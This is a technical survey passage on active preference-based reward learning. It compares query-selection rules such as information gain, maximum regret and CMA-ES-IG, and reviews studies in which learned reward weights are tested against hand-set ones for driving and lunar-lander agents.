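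Wilde and colleagues drew 3,000 random weight vectors for a simulated driving task to see how common such harmless differences are. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the losses from the resulting paths fell into a few clusters, the same pattern as the car's tipping points.

Their main experiment compared maximum regret with information gain over ten queries, repeated 200 times per task with simulated users. It measured how much worse the learned path was than the best path under the user's true weights. On the driving task with four sub-rewards, the two rules did about equally well. Maximum regret was ahead between queries 2 and 8, and information gain was slightly ahead at the end.

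The two methods differed more when there were more sub-rewards. In a driving task with a longer list of sub-rewards, information gain made little progress after query 6 and finished with a median error of about 5%, while three quarters of the runs with maximum regret were close to zero error by query 8. In the third task, which had 19 weights, a mobile robot crossed a building with 18 areas that a user might want it to use or avoid. Nearly all runs with maximum regret found the best path after five queries. With information gain, the average error was still about 15% after eight queries, although more than half the runs had found the best path.

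On that third task, one rule nearly always found the right behaviour, even though both recovered the weights equally badly. A designer who looked only at the weights would have concluded that neither rule had worked.

Maximum regret's queries were also easy to answer, even though its score has no term for ease of answering. In the four-weight driving task, simulated users picked the truly better trajectory with an average probability of 0.94, compared with 0.84 for information gain. Trajectories that differ a lot in return are easier to tell apart.

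In the driving tasks, information gain chose from 500,000 pairs of random paths and maximum regret from 40,000 pairs of optimal ones. Wilde and colleagues report that information gain's results there didn't change when it used optimal paths, so the difference in results probably came from the rule itself. They did not run a user study or test random choice.

The rule's main drawback is that it requires finding the best trajectory for every sampled weight vector. Wilde and colleagues did this in advance for 200 vectors. This takes little computation with a route planner, but if finding the best behaviour means training a policy, it takes 200 training runs before the first question. An optimiser that returns a poor path also distorts the score, so Wilde and colleagues had to check their driving paths against a stored collection.

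### Learning rewards only up to the behaviour they produce

Maximum regret fixes one idea of what matters, the best trajectory. Ellis and colleagues let the designer supply their own. The designer chooses a function f(w, w′) that measures how alike two reward functions are in whatever respect counts, and the algorithm asks the question whose answer should leave the remaining candidates as alike as possible. Their generalized acquisition function ("acquisition function" is the usual technical name for a selection rule) is

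score = sum over answers q of: average of [P(q | w)·P(q | w′)·f(w, w′)] / average of P(q | w)

Both averages use vectors drawn from the current posterior. For each possible answer, the multiplication gives more weight to pairs of vectors that both predict that answer. The result is the average similarity between two vectors drawn from the posterior after that answer, so the algorithm doesn't need to sample from a new posterior for each one.

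The four-vector example shows how this can change the choice of query. Suppose vectors 1, 2 and 3 all make the car drive to the goal, and only vector 4 makes it circle. We define f as 1 if two vectors lead to the same behaviour and 0 otherwise. Before any question, two randomly drawn vectors agree 62.5% of the time. Query 1 should raise this to 70.5%, and query 3 to 83.9%. Maximizing information gain means choosing query 1 because its answer reveals more about the weights, but the answer to query 3 reveals more about what the car should do.

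Ellis and colleagues tested three versions of f. One compares the answers that two reward functions predict for a set of queries. Another compares how the two functions rank a set of trajectories. The last uses a distance called EPIC, which ignores changes to a reward function, such as potential shaping, that can't affect the best policy. The researchers also show that their formula reduces to information gain when f is the logarithm of the posterior probability.

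The experiments tested how well rewards learned in one setting worked in another. A synthetic test had 15 sub-rewards, ten of which were distributed differently in the second setting. In a simulated feeding task, the algorithm learned a reward from questions about one model of robot arm and applied it to a different model. In a third test, it learned a standard of writing quality from comments on a veterinary forum and applied it to a philosophy forum. In all three, rewards learned with the new rule transferred better than those learned with information gain, by up to 85%.

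These tests favoured the new rule because the algorithm had trajectories or queries representing the second setting in advance, which information gain could not use. The tests used only simulated users and again left out random choice. On the forum task, the version that compares predicted answers was better at ranking comments than the version designed for ranking, so a designer who picks the f that seems to fit a goal may not get the best results on that goal.

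### Mediocre behaviour near convergence

When an algorithm chooses queries by information gain, the behaviour on screen often doesn't improve as the algorithm learns, even though the person answering might expect it to. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Improving through Interaction*.

Information gain is high when the algorithm can't predict the answer and the person can give it easily. The algorithm can't predict the answer when the options have equal returns under its best estimate of the weights, and the person can answer more easily when the options are far apart. Dennler and colleagues picture the sub-reward totals of all possible trajectories as a ball, with the estimated weights as an arrow pointing to the best trajectory on its surface. Options near the tip of the arrow can have equal returns, but they are close together and hard to tell apart. The tied options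 that are furthest apart are on the equator, where the return is zero, halfway between the best and the worst.

As the estimate approaches the person's true weights, this equator approaches the true one. The person therefore keeps seeing mediocre options even as the estimate improves. When Dennler and colleagues simulated this, the options shown had an average true return of 0.00, on a scale where the best possible trajectory scores 1.

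Their remedy builds on CMA-ES, the Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy, which searches for good trajectories directly. CMA-ES keeps a cloud of promising points in the space of sub-reward totals, and the person ranks a few of them. CMA-ES then moves the centre of the cloud towards the points the person preferred and stretches the cloud in directions that look promising. The options improve over time, but they often lie close together, which makes them hard to rank.

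CMA-ES-IG adds a step that spreads the options out:

1. Draw many points from the cloud.
2. Group them into as many clusters as there are options to show.
3. Show the trajectory at the centre of each cluster.
4. Ask the person to rank the trajectories.
5. Update the posterior over the weights, treating the ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining option.
6. Move and reshape the cloud, and return to step 1.

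Despite the "IG" in its name, the method never calculates information gain. It uses clustering in place of the part of the formula that favours distinct options. It also drops the part that favours ties, which lets the options improve.

Dennler and colleagues tested each method with 100 simulated users, who ranked four options in each of 30 rounds. The table shows the cosine similarity between the learned and true weights, averaged over all the rounds, so learning quickly in the early rounds raises a method's average.

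| Number of weights | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

CMA-ES-IG was significantly less accurate than information gain with four or eight weights, but significantly more accurate with 16 or 32. Its options were better at every size, with an average return of 0.82 for four weights and 0.53 for 32. With 32 weights, it took about 5 milliseconds to choose a query, while information gain took more than 6 seconds. Finding the most informative set of options gets harder as weights are added, so information gain may have been less accurate with 16 or 32 weights because its search failed to find that set, but the experiment doesn't rule out that the most informative set is the wrong one to look for.

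Fourteen people then used all three methods to teach a robot arm to hand over objects and a small tabletop robot to express emotions, ranking three options at a time. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated how well the robot adapted to them at 5.2 for CMA-ES-IG and 4.5 for information gain. Their ratings for ease of use were similar, at 5.5 and 5.1. On average, they ranked CMA-ES-IG first and information gain last among the three methods. The study measured which method this small group of young adults liked, but it could not measure which one learned their preferences best because their true weights were unknown.

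Liking the process matters less to a designer tuning a reward function than to someone teaching a household robot. Better options may even make the collision weight harder to learn, because the person sees fewer of the failures needed to learn it. Dennler and colleagues didn't test whether this happens. Their method also starts from a collection of varied behaviours that already perform the task, which a designer may not have.

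### Margins over random choice

Most of these studies compared a new rule with an earlier active rule, not with random choice.

| Rule | Users and queries | Main measure | Margin over random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume removal (Sadigh and colleagues) | Simulated driving, then a user study | Speed of convergence | Faster than non-active methods in simulation |
| Information gain (Bıyık and colleagues) | 100 simulated users; 15 and 12 people, 15 queries per rule | Similarity to true weights; ratings | Slightly fewer wrong answers; learning speed not compared |
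| Maximum regret (Wilde and colleagues) | 200 simulated runs, 10 queries | Loss from the learned path | Not tested |
| Generalized acquisition function (Ellis and colleagues) | 50 to 100 simulated runs per task | Likeness to the true reward | Not tested |
| CMA-ES-IG (Dennler and colleagues) | 100 simulated users, 30 rankings; 14 people | Similarity to true weights; ratings | Not tested |

Information gain had a clearer advantage in the mini-golf study described earlier, where the reward learned from its queries predicted 12 percentage points more of people's test answers than the reward learned from random queries. However, that study modelled the reward as a Gaussian process. For rewards that are weighted sums, simulations by Mindermann and colleagues also favoured active queries, but those queries compared reward functions rather than trajectories.

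Maximum regret matched or beat information gain, which suggests that it also beats random choice, but only if information gain would have beaten random choice on the same tasks with the same pools. In Merker and colleagues' kitchen experiment, information gain and random choice led to the same errors when the prior was misleading.

### When to stop asking

Many experiments stop after a fixed number of queries. This is simple and makes methods easy to compare, but it ignores how clear the person's answers have been.

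Bıyık and colleagues give each query a cost and subtract it from the information gain. The algorithm stops when the best remaining query has a negative score. The cost can be the same for every query or lower for queries that are easier to interpret. In one experiment, it was lower for pairs that differed mainly in a single sub-reward. In simulation, the algorithm stopped close to the best moment on all the tasks.

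In the earlier example with three speed weights, the query "drive" or "circle" is worth 0.49 bits at first. If each question costs 0.2 bits, the algorithm asks it. If the answer is "drive", the best next question is the same query, but it is now worth 0.17 bits, so the algorithm stops. With a cost of 0.1 bits, it would ask again.

The designer has to set that cost, and few people know how many bits of information a minute of their time is worth. Bıyık and colleagues chose it by simulating users and finding where learning levelled off. Their proof that the rule is optimal treats later queries as fixed in advance. When each query depends on the last answer, an answer can make the next query more valuable than any query was before, so the rule can stop too early.

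A threshold in units of reward is easier to interpret. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) calculate how much an answer should improve the agent's behaviour, and ask the question only if the improvement exceeds a threshold. In the car example, before any question, driving has the highest average return, 5.93. Asking "drive" or "circle" and acting on the answer raises the expected return to 6.46, so the question is worth 0.53 units of reward.

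After the answer "drive", one more answer can't change the policy, because driving would still have the higher expected return even if the person said "circle". Asking again therefore has no value when looking only one question ahead, but the information rule with a cost of 0.1 bits would still have asked. However, looking one question ahead misses that two answers of "circle" in a row would be enough to make the car circle.

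Myers and colleagues designed their method for an agent that is already at work. The agent asks about its next action instead of complete trajectories, and it relies on estimates of future reward learned in advance for many possible preferences. In a driving simulation, the method scored higher and asked fewer questions than two alternatives, one that asked at random moments and one that asked when the agent was uncertain. Since the random-timing alternative still asked about the two actions it rated highest, the result supports the method's choice of when to ask more than its choice of what to ask. Myers and colleagues set the threshold for asking by finding a value that produced roughly the number of questions they wanted, so in practice it worked much like a budget.

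The generalized acquisition function suggests another stopping rule. Once all the still-plausible weight vectors are alike in the way the designer cares about, more answers can't help. The designer could check this by sampling a few vectors from the posterior, training a policy on each, and comparing the results.

### Which rule to use

For a weighted sum with up to about eight sub-rewards, information gain is the sensible default. It needs no optimal trajectories, it avoids pairs that people can't tell apart, and it was the most accurate of the three methods that Dennler and colleagues compared at that size. Two methods from 2026, Tung and colleagues' CRED and one by Merker and colleagues, select queries this way. There is little reason to use volume removal, because information gain takes about as much computation and doesn't share its main flaw.

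Maximum regret is a better choice when the designer cares only about the resulting behaviour and has a fast planner. Its advantage should be largest when the reward has many weights, most of which rarely affect the best trajectory, as in the building with 18 areas. The generalized acquisition function is worth the extra work when people will teach the reward in a simulator and use it on a real robot, provided the designer can describe the robot's setting well enough to choose f.

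CMA-ES-IG suits problems with 16 or more weights, and people who would give up if the robot didn't seem to be learning. A designer using it to set a collision penalty should add some deliberately bad trajectories to the options.

Random choice is reasonable when the pool is small, most pairs are informative, or the designer doubts the prior and the choice model. A few random queries are also useful alongside any active method, with their answers kept out of the training data and used to test the learned reward. Active methods pick unusual queries, so accuracy on those queries is a misleading estimate of how well the reward predicts the person's choices on ordinary pairs.

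## Choosing comparisons for neural network rewards and in batches

Volume removal and information gain both rely on samplers that work well only with a few weights, but even a small reward network with two hidden layers of 64 units has 4,096 weights between those layers alone. Assuming that the posterior is a Gaussian (a bell curve) doesn't solve the problem, because the algorithm would have to track how each parameter varies with every other. For 4,096 parameters, that takes a table of nearly 17 million entries, which the algorithm would have to revise after every answer.

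Choosing one query at a time is slow even when the reward has only a handful of weights. On five simulated tasks with three to six sub-rewards, Bıyık and Sadigh needed 79 to 189 seconds of computation to choose each query by volume removal. People answer much faster; contractors comparing short clips for Christiano and colleagues took 3 to 5 seconds per query. Even on the quickest of the five tasks, a person answering 150 queries would spend more than three hours waiting.

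### Choosing ten queries at once

Bıyık and Sadigh therefore choose ten queries at a time and update the posterior only after all ten answers. This reduced the average time to about 4 to 6 seconds per query. But the algorithm can't use the answer to one query when it picks the other nine in the batch.

Bıyık and Sadigh keep the 200 highest-scoring queries out of 500,000 and look for ten that differ from one another. Simply taking the top ten would waste most of the batch. If "drive" or "circle" scores highest for the car and the pool has many recordings of each, the person would answer ten versions of the same question. Bıyık and Sadigh describe each query by φ(A) − φ(B), the difference between its two trajectories' sub-reward totals, so two queries count as similar if they pose nearly the same trade-off.

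One way to spread out the batch is to sort the 200 queries into ten clusters and take the medoid of each, which is the query with the smallest average distance to the rest of its cluster. A variant first discards every query that isn't on the outer boundary of the 200. This may also counteract volume removal's preference for near-identical trajectories, whose differences are close to zero. The best method on average, successive elimination, is simpler:

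1. Find the two remaining queries that are most alike.
2. Discard the one with the lower score.
3. Repeat until ten are left.

Suppose four queries score 0.50, 0.49, 0.45 and 0.40. The first two are nearly identical, and so are the last two. Choosing a batch of two by score alone selects the first two. Successive elimination discards the queries at 0.49 and 0.40 and keeps those at 0.50 and 0.45, so the person answers two different questions.

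The highest-scoring query always stays in the batch, because only a higher-scoring one could eliminate it. Bıyık and Sadigh use this to extend an earlier guarantee for volume removal to batches, but the extended guarantee is weak. Their proof assumes that the other nine queries in a batch of ten contribute nothing, so it allows for ten times as many queries as choosing them one at a time.

In Bıyık and Sadigh's synthetic test with error-prone simulated users, choosing comparisons one at a time gave the most learning per query. Successive elimination came next, followed by the two medoid methods and then choice by score alone, and all of them beat random choice. In lunar landing and ball tossing, however, one-at-a-time choice did poorly. Bıyık and Sadigh think its optimiser got stuck while searching a continuous space of trajectories, whereas the batch methods chose from a fixed sample. These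 comparisons and the timings therefore mix the effect of batching with that of the search method.

Ten people also answered 150 queries chosen by successive elimination, but none answered random queries for comparison. About 70 queries were enough to learn sensible driving, and about 100 to learn which basket someone wanted a ball tossed into. Two people's driving preferences remained less certain than the others'. One preferred a collision to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed.

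### Disagreement and entropy

When the reward is a neural network, many researchers replace the posterior with an ensemble, a few networks trained separately on the answers so far. If those answers are enough to determine which of two trajectories is better, the networks should agree. If not, random differences in training should make their predictions differ.

Christiano and colleagues trained three networks, each on a random sample of the answers drawn with replacement. They sampled ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) measures disagreement as p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of networks that predict a person will prefer the first clip. With three networks, a pair can score only 0 or 2/9, so this formula can't rank the pairs on which the networks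 disagree. The variance of the predicted probabilities gives finer scores.

A rule that takes less computation needs only one network and picks the query whose predicted answer has the highest entropy, meaning the prediction is closest to 50–50. This entropy is the information gain formula without the subtracted term. The table applies the rules to the three queries from the earlier example, treating each of its four weight vectors as one member of an ensemble.

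| | Variance of predictions | Entropy of average prediction | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Query 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Query 3 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.41 |

Entropy gives the useless query 2 the top score, as volume removal did. Disagreement gives it zero because all four vectors make the same prediction. It also ranks the queries in the same order as information gain. Disagreement is therefore sound in principle, but three networks are a very small sample of the networks that could fit the answers.

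### Early results against random choice

Christiano and colleagues' rule did worse than random queries on some tasks. They compared the two using 700 simulated answers for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game.

Later results were mixed. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) used a simulated four-legged robot to compare selection rules for PEBBLE, which learns a reward network while training the agent. Over ten runs, disagreement and entropy beat random choice, but a rule that spread queries widely over the pool did not. The two successful rules also chose more pairs that the simulated user judged equal, so their advantage didn't come from choosing easier comparisons. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), disagreement helped on some robot tasks, especially opening a drawer, and made no difference on others.

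The benefit of active choice can also depend on when it begins. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) tested choosing queries by ensemble disagreement on recordings of a simulated cheetah moving at random. This beat random choice whether it began after 25, 50 or 100 initial queries, but the advantage was largest at 50, probably because 25 answers were too few to train a useful ensemble and 100 were enough to learn a good reward without active choice.

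*LEMUR* (2026), which presents a method for learning from several teachers with different preferences, found only a modest gain from using entropy to choose queries from ten times as many candidates. The amount of behaviour shown in each query mattered more. Christiano and colleagues had found that longer clips were more helpful per clip, though less helpful per frame. A designer can therefore get more from each answer by lengthening the clips, without any selection rule.

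### Asking about what the agent does now

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for these weak results. Many agents store their past experience, and a selection rule searches all of it for informative pairs. These pairs often show behaviour that the current policy rarely produces, so the answers improve the reward model overall but do little to help the agent with the decisions it now faces. When Hu and colleagues trained an agent to cross a square to a goal, random and disagreement-based selection both often chose clips from places the current policy seldom visited.

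Their method, QPA, draws queries at random from the agent's ten most recent trajectories. It also takes half of the agent's training experience from those trajectories, and it cuts each answered pair of clips into many shorter pairs to get more training data for the reward. On six movement tasks and three manipulation tasks, QPA outperformed two methods that chose queries by disagreement, using the same number of simulated answers. When Hu and colleagues added QPA's parts one at a time, querying recent trajectories helped, but the best results also needed the change to the agent's training. Drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from all stored trajectories worsened performance.

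QPA picks pairs at random from its pool, so its success supports choosing a relevant pool rather than searching that pool for the most informative pair. Misalignment also cannot explain every earlier failure. Hu and colleagues note that it does not arise when an agent learns only from its latest behaviour. Christiano and colleagues trained their agents this way, yet choosing comparisons by disagreement still made results worse on some tasks.

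Recent behaviour can also be too narrow. If the car has settled into circling, two recent clips will both show circling, and comparing them provides no evidence about the progress weight. Hu and colleagues reply that searching old experience finds good behaviour only by chance. Their argument is stronger for neural networks than for weighted sums, because a network can be accurate for one kind of behaviour and wrong for another. A weighted sum uses the same weights everywhere, so an answer about old behaviour can still improve the reward for current behaviour.

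### PreferenceEKF

PreferenceEKF tries to make information gain practical for neural networks. Zhou and Bıyık introduced it in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. Networks have far more parameters than most tasks need, so the method keeps a probability distribution over a small set of directions in which the parameters can move. This set is called a subspace. In the main experiments, it worked as follows:

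1. Train one reward network on eight answered queries for 420 small steps, saving the parameters along the way.
2. Discard the first 20 saved versions and keep every other one after that, which leaves 200.
3. Use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find the main directions in which those versions differ. Any point in the subspace is now a list of 200 numbers, z, and the full parameters are θ = Az + θ*. The columns of A are the directions, and θ* is the final saved version.
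4. Start with a Gaussian over z, centred on zero.
5. Draw 100 values of z, convert each into a full network, and use their predictions to calculate the information gain of candidate queries.
6. Ask the best query, update the Gaussian with the answer, and return to step 5.

A Gaussian over 200 numbers needs a table of only 40,000 entries. The update in step 6 uses an extended Kalman filter, the "EKF" in the name, which replaces the curved choice model with a straight-line approximation around the current mean. If z were a single number, the update would be

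gain = variance × slope / (slope² × variance + noise)

new mean = old mean + gain × (answer − predicted probability)

new variance = old variance × (1 − gain × slope)

The answer is 1 if the person prefers A and 0 if they prefer B. The slope is how fast the predicted probability of A changes with z. Suppose the variance is 1, the noise is 0.07, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25. If the person picks A, the mean rises by 0.94 and the variance falls to 0.53. If the network had predicted A with 95% probability, the slope would be about 0.05, and the same answer would raise the mean by only 0.03 and leave the variance at 0.97. An answer that the network predicted with high probability therefore changes the mean and variance little. The filter never has to revisit old answers.

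Zhou and Bıyık tested the method on 12 sets of recordings of simulated robots running and hopping, a robot hand twirling a pen, and an agent crossing mazes. After the eight initial answers, each method received 60 more from a simulated user who answered roughly 5% to 15% of queries incorrectly. Zhou and Bıyık measured throughout learning how well the learned reward predicted 3,000 test answers.

They compared PreferenceEKF with four other ways of representing uncertainty:

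- an ensemble of five networks
- dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network to produce different predictions
- a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around one trained network
- last-layer sampling, which runs the No-U-Turn Sampler on only the network's final layer

When it chose comparisons by information gain, PreferenceEKF predicted answers significantly better than the ensemble, dropout and Laplace, and about as well as last-layer sampling. The table shows how much each method gained from active choice, measured by the area under its log-likelihood curve. Log-likelihood measures how well a method predicts answers.

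| Method | Active score minus random score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

PreferenceEKF's gain from active choice was not statistically significant. With active queries, it scored 0.05 higher than the active ensemble, so even with random queries it scored about 0.04 higher than that ensemble. In these tests, a better way of learning from the answers raised scores more than a better choice of queries. When Zhou and Bıyık replaced information gain with disagreement or entropy, active choice did not improve PreferenceEKF at all.

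PreferenceEKF's clearest advantage was speed. A run with active queries took about 12 minutes, roughly a fifth of the ensemble's time, while Laplace took almost 6 hours and last-layer sampling took 13 hours. PreferenceEKF was faster partly because the other methods retrained on all the answers after every query. When Zhou and Bıyık limited this retraining to match PreferenceEKF's computation, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace failed to learn the preferences, while last-layer sampling still did well but ran more slowly.

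Results were worse on crowd-sourced human answers, where no method predicted preferences well and none did better with active queries than with random ones. Zhou and Bıyık suspect that the answers came from people with different preferences, which a Gaussian represents poorly because it has a single peak. PreferenceEKF is also sensitive to its noise settings, which, like β, the designer has to choose by hand. If the settings make each update too strong, the network overfits after a few queries, and if they make it too weak, the network barely learns.

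### Pairs of responses for language models

For a language model, a query is usually a prompt with two responses. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) proves that on some problems, a learner that draws prompts at random will probably end up with a policy much worse than the best one. The proof relies on a rare prompt that the learner is likely to miss. For example, if only one prompt in 1,000 matters, 100 random draws miss it about 90% of the time. The proof shows that active choice can be necessary, but not how often real collections of prompts contain such rare, important prompts.

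Two studies from 2026 tested active choice and reached different conclusions. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model from comparisons without training a separate reward model. Their active rule picked the prompts on which the model's responses were most uncertain, then the pairs of responses with the largest difference in the reward implied by the model. Other AI models judged the responses. Compared with random choice, active choice did not consistently increase how often the judges preferred the trained model, and each round took about 20 times as long.

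Active selection made training more stable for one small model, Gemma-2B. With random pairs, some runs on harmlessness data damaged the model's general abilities. Under one judge, its average score on standard benchmarks fell by nearly 10 points with random pairs but hardly changed with active pairs. The other models showed much smaller differences. Oh and colleagues tested only one active selection rule, and because DPO has no separate reward model, their results are indirect evidence about active reward learning.

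In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on actively chosen comparisons. For each prompt, they collected responses from 30 language models and used an ensemble to estimate each response's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate. A selection rule then chose one pair of responses per prompt for a large language model to compare. Their two new selection rules beat random choice on tests of both the reward models and the language models fine-tuned on the data. The new rules also matched or exceeded non-active methods with as little as one sixth of the comparisons.

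The successful rules select pairs with a large difference in quality rather than pairs whose comparisons are hard to predict. One of them, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest plausible difference, given the uncertainty in the predictions. If the predicted rewards differ by 3, for example, one outcome already has a 95% probability, so the comparison can provide at most 0.29 bits of information. Melikidze and colleagues nevertheless found that pairs with large differences made better training data than the pairs with the most uncertain comparisons.

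Oh and colleagues' rule also favoured large differences, so favouring them can't by itself explain why only one study found a clear benefit. The response pools may explain it better. Melikidze and colleagues could pair a response from a weak model with one from a strong model. Oh and colleagues chose among several responses from the model they were training, and they suggest that random pairs from such a pool are already informative, leaving little for active choice to improve.

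## How learned weights change the trained policy

Most tests of selection rules stop once the algorithm has estimated the weights, although a designer still has to train an agent on them. A few studies have compared agents trained on learned weights with agents trained on hand-set weights. Learned weights did better in some of these comparisons, but none fully separates the effect of good learning from the effect of poorly chosen hand-set weights.

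### Six weights for a car in CARLA

In *Designing Reward Functions Using Active Preference Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Ge, Zhou and Li (2024) trained a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The car had to reach a destination using a front camera and readings such as its speed and distance from the goal. It had no map or planned route, and its start and destination varied randomly among a fixed set of points. The streets had no moving obstacles, and the car could ignore traffic laws.

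The reward had six sub-rewards. The car gained reward for arriving within half a metre of the destination, for getting closer at each step, and for driving at 25 to 50 km/h. It lost reward for colliding, for running out of time and for standing still too long.

Ge and colleagues prepared a pool of 50 trajectories. A conventional driving program produced 20% of them, special policies such as staying parked produced 5%, and random policies produced most of the rest. The algorithm chose 40 queries by information gain and sampled the posterior with the No-U-Turn Sampler. These are the learned and hand-set weights, with the six sub-rewards in the same order:

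learned: (0.4099, 0.038, 0.5687, −0.1763, 0.6869, 0.0643)

hand-set: (0.20, 0.40, 0.50, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30)

The two weight vectors have almost the same length, 1.00 and 0.97, so they differ mainly in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60. Much of this difference comes from one sub-reward, whose learned weight is negative where the designer chose 0.50. As a result, one reward function encourages behavior that the other penalizes. Without that sub-reward, the cosine similarity would be 0.82.

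Ge and colleagues report that the learned collision weight was much smaller than the hand-set one. They had penalised collisions heavily to encourage safe driving, but found that raising the penalty could make the car rotate on the spot or stand still. The car in the running example likewise starts circling once wc passes 15.

### Success with learned and hand-set weights

Ge and colleagues then trained cars with each set of weights for 50 million steps, using two algorithms. Soft actor–critic (SAC) is a standard algorithm that also rewards the agent for varying its actions. DRLNDT, from the group's earlier work, uses a transformer to process the car's recent history. The group counted a trip as successful only if the car reached its destination without human help or risky manoeuvres.

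| Algorithm | Weights | Success rate | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRLNDT | Hand-set | 0.11 | 32.2 |
| DRLNDT | Learned | 0.59 | 43.6 |
| SAC | Hand-set | 0.05 | 43.1 |
| SAC | Learned | 0.41 | 48.3 |

The gains are large, and the same learned weights produced them with both algorithms. But the comparison involves only one learned vector and one hand-set vector. Ge and colleagues did not retrain with slightly changed versions of either vector, so the experiment doesn't show that the policy has become less sensitive to the reward weights.

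The hand-set weights may also have been easy to beat. In the group's earlier study, DRLNDT reached a fixed destination from a fixed start 99% of the time. But Ge and colleagues say that their existing reward gave the car too little guidance once the start and destination varied, and they don't describe trying to retune it by hand. They already knew that a heavy collision penalty could make the car stop, so reducing the penalty was an obvious next step. Training a car with only that change would have shown how much of the gain depended on the 40 comparisons.

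Ge and colleagues presumably calculated each car's mean reward with the weights it had trained on, so mean rewards are comparable only between rows with the same weights. With the learned weights, SAC earned more reward than DRLNDT but succeeded less often. With the hand-set weights, too, the algorithm that earned more reward succeeded less often. The learned reward therefore led to better driving but did not rank the finished policies as the designer would. This matters because Ge and colleagues used reward to choose which version of each policy to evaluate.

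The success rates also don't show how the other trips failed. Even with the better algorithm, 41% of trips failed, and stopping short of the destination is very different from hitting a wall. A designer who accepts a much smaller collision weight would want to know how often the car crashes.

Choosing the queries actively may not have contributed to these gains. In a test with a simulated user, Ge and colleagues found that queries chosen by information gain brought the estimated weights closer to the true ones than random queries did. But they didn't train a car on weights learned from random queries.

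The procedure was also slow. A real person often took more than eight hours to give 40 answers, or over 12 minutes per answer on average. The same number took about five hours with a simulated user, so much of the time was probably spent on computation. Updates became much slower after about ten answers, and results with the simulated user levelled off after about 20. Stopping after 20 answers would probably have saved more than half the time.

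### Eight weights for a lunar lander

Muslimani and colleagues compared learned weights with those of several designers. The task was to land a simulated spacecraft between two flags, and the reward had eight sub-rewards. Four measure step-to-step changes in distance from the pad, speed, tilt and leg contact. The other four record use of the side and main engines, crashes and safe landings.

Eleven practitioners with advanced degrees set the weights to match the preferences of a domain expert, who was one of the paper's authors. The expert had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and the practitioners watched 15 of those pairs. Each time they changed a weight, they could see the new returns of the two trajectories in each pair. Six of them also saw the reward function's TAC, which measures how well it agrees with the expert.

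Unlike in ordinary trial and error, none of the practitioners could train an agent while tuning, because training took too long for an interactive study. The five people without TAC scores could still use the expert's comparisons to check whether the preferred trajectory had the higher return.

Muslimani and colleagues trained five agents on each person's final weights and tested them on 125 landings. A landing counted as successful if at least one leg touched down on the pad. They also fitted weights directly to the expert's 148 answers, ten times with each of two losses, and trained agents on the resulting weights. The pairs came from agents trained on varied reward functions and were not actively selected.

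| Source of weights | Reward functions | Mean success rate | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners without TAC | 5 | 0.20 | 0.24 to 0.68 |
| Practitioners with TAC | 6 | 0.63 | 0.42 to 0.81 |
| Learned with cross-entropy | 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 to 0.85 |
| Learned with Soft-TAC | 10 | 0.70 | 0.81 to 0.88 |
| Environment's default | 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

The difference between the two groups of practitioners was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but only in a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value. The average of 0.20 also comes from one person, whose weights led to landings on the pad 99% of the time. The other four people's weights never led to a landing on the pad.

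Soft-TAC significantly outperformed the practitioners who tuned without TAC (p = 0.04 after correction for multiple tests). It did not significantly outperform cross-entropy (p = 0.29) or the practitioners who saw TAC scores (p = 0.41). Muslimani and colleagues don't report a test of cross-entropy against the practitioners, so their evidence that learned weights beat hand-set ones comes from Soft-TAC, the less common of the two losses.

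The clearest benefit of fitting the weights automatically was less work. Practitioners who saw TAC scores changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those who didn't, and reported a workload about 30% lower. However, they needed the expert's comparisons as much as the learning algorithm did. A designer who already has 148 comparisons has little reason to tune eight weights by hand to match them.

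The default reward also uses hand-set weights, which the environment's designers chose and which range in magnitude from 0.03 to 100. On average, it outperformed every other entry in the table. Muslimani and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on performance rather than a competing method, but the result still shows that learned weights can fall well short of good hand-set ones.

### Why matching the expert did not guarantee a landing

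The default reward matched the expert's rankings less closely than any of the learned rewards. Its TAC of 0.62 means that, if there were no ties, it ranked about 81% of pairs as the expert did, compared with about 92% for a typical learned reward. Yet agents trained on the default reward always landed on the pad.

Two practitioners chose weights that make this mismatch especially clear:

| Sub-reward | First practitioner | Second practitioner |
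|---|---|---|
| Distance from pad | −1 | −1 |
| Speed | 0 | 0.1 |
| Tilt | −1 | −0.1 |
| Leg contact | 1 | 1 |
| Side engine | −0.1 | 0 |
| Main engine | −0.1 | 0 |
| Crash | −10 | −10 |
| Safe landing | 10 | 10 |
| TAC | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Success rate | 0 | 1.00 |

The cosine similarity between these two weight vectors is 0.998, compared with 0.60 for the two CARLA vectors. Even so, training with the first vector produced no successful landings, while training with the second produced only successful ones. The first vector also has the higher TAC.

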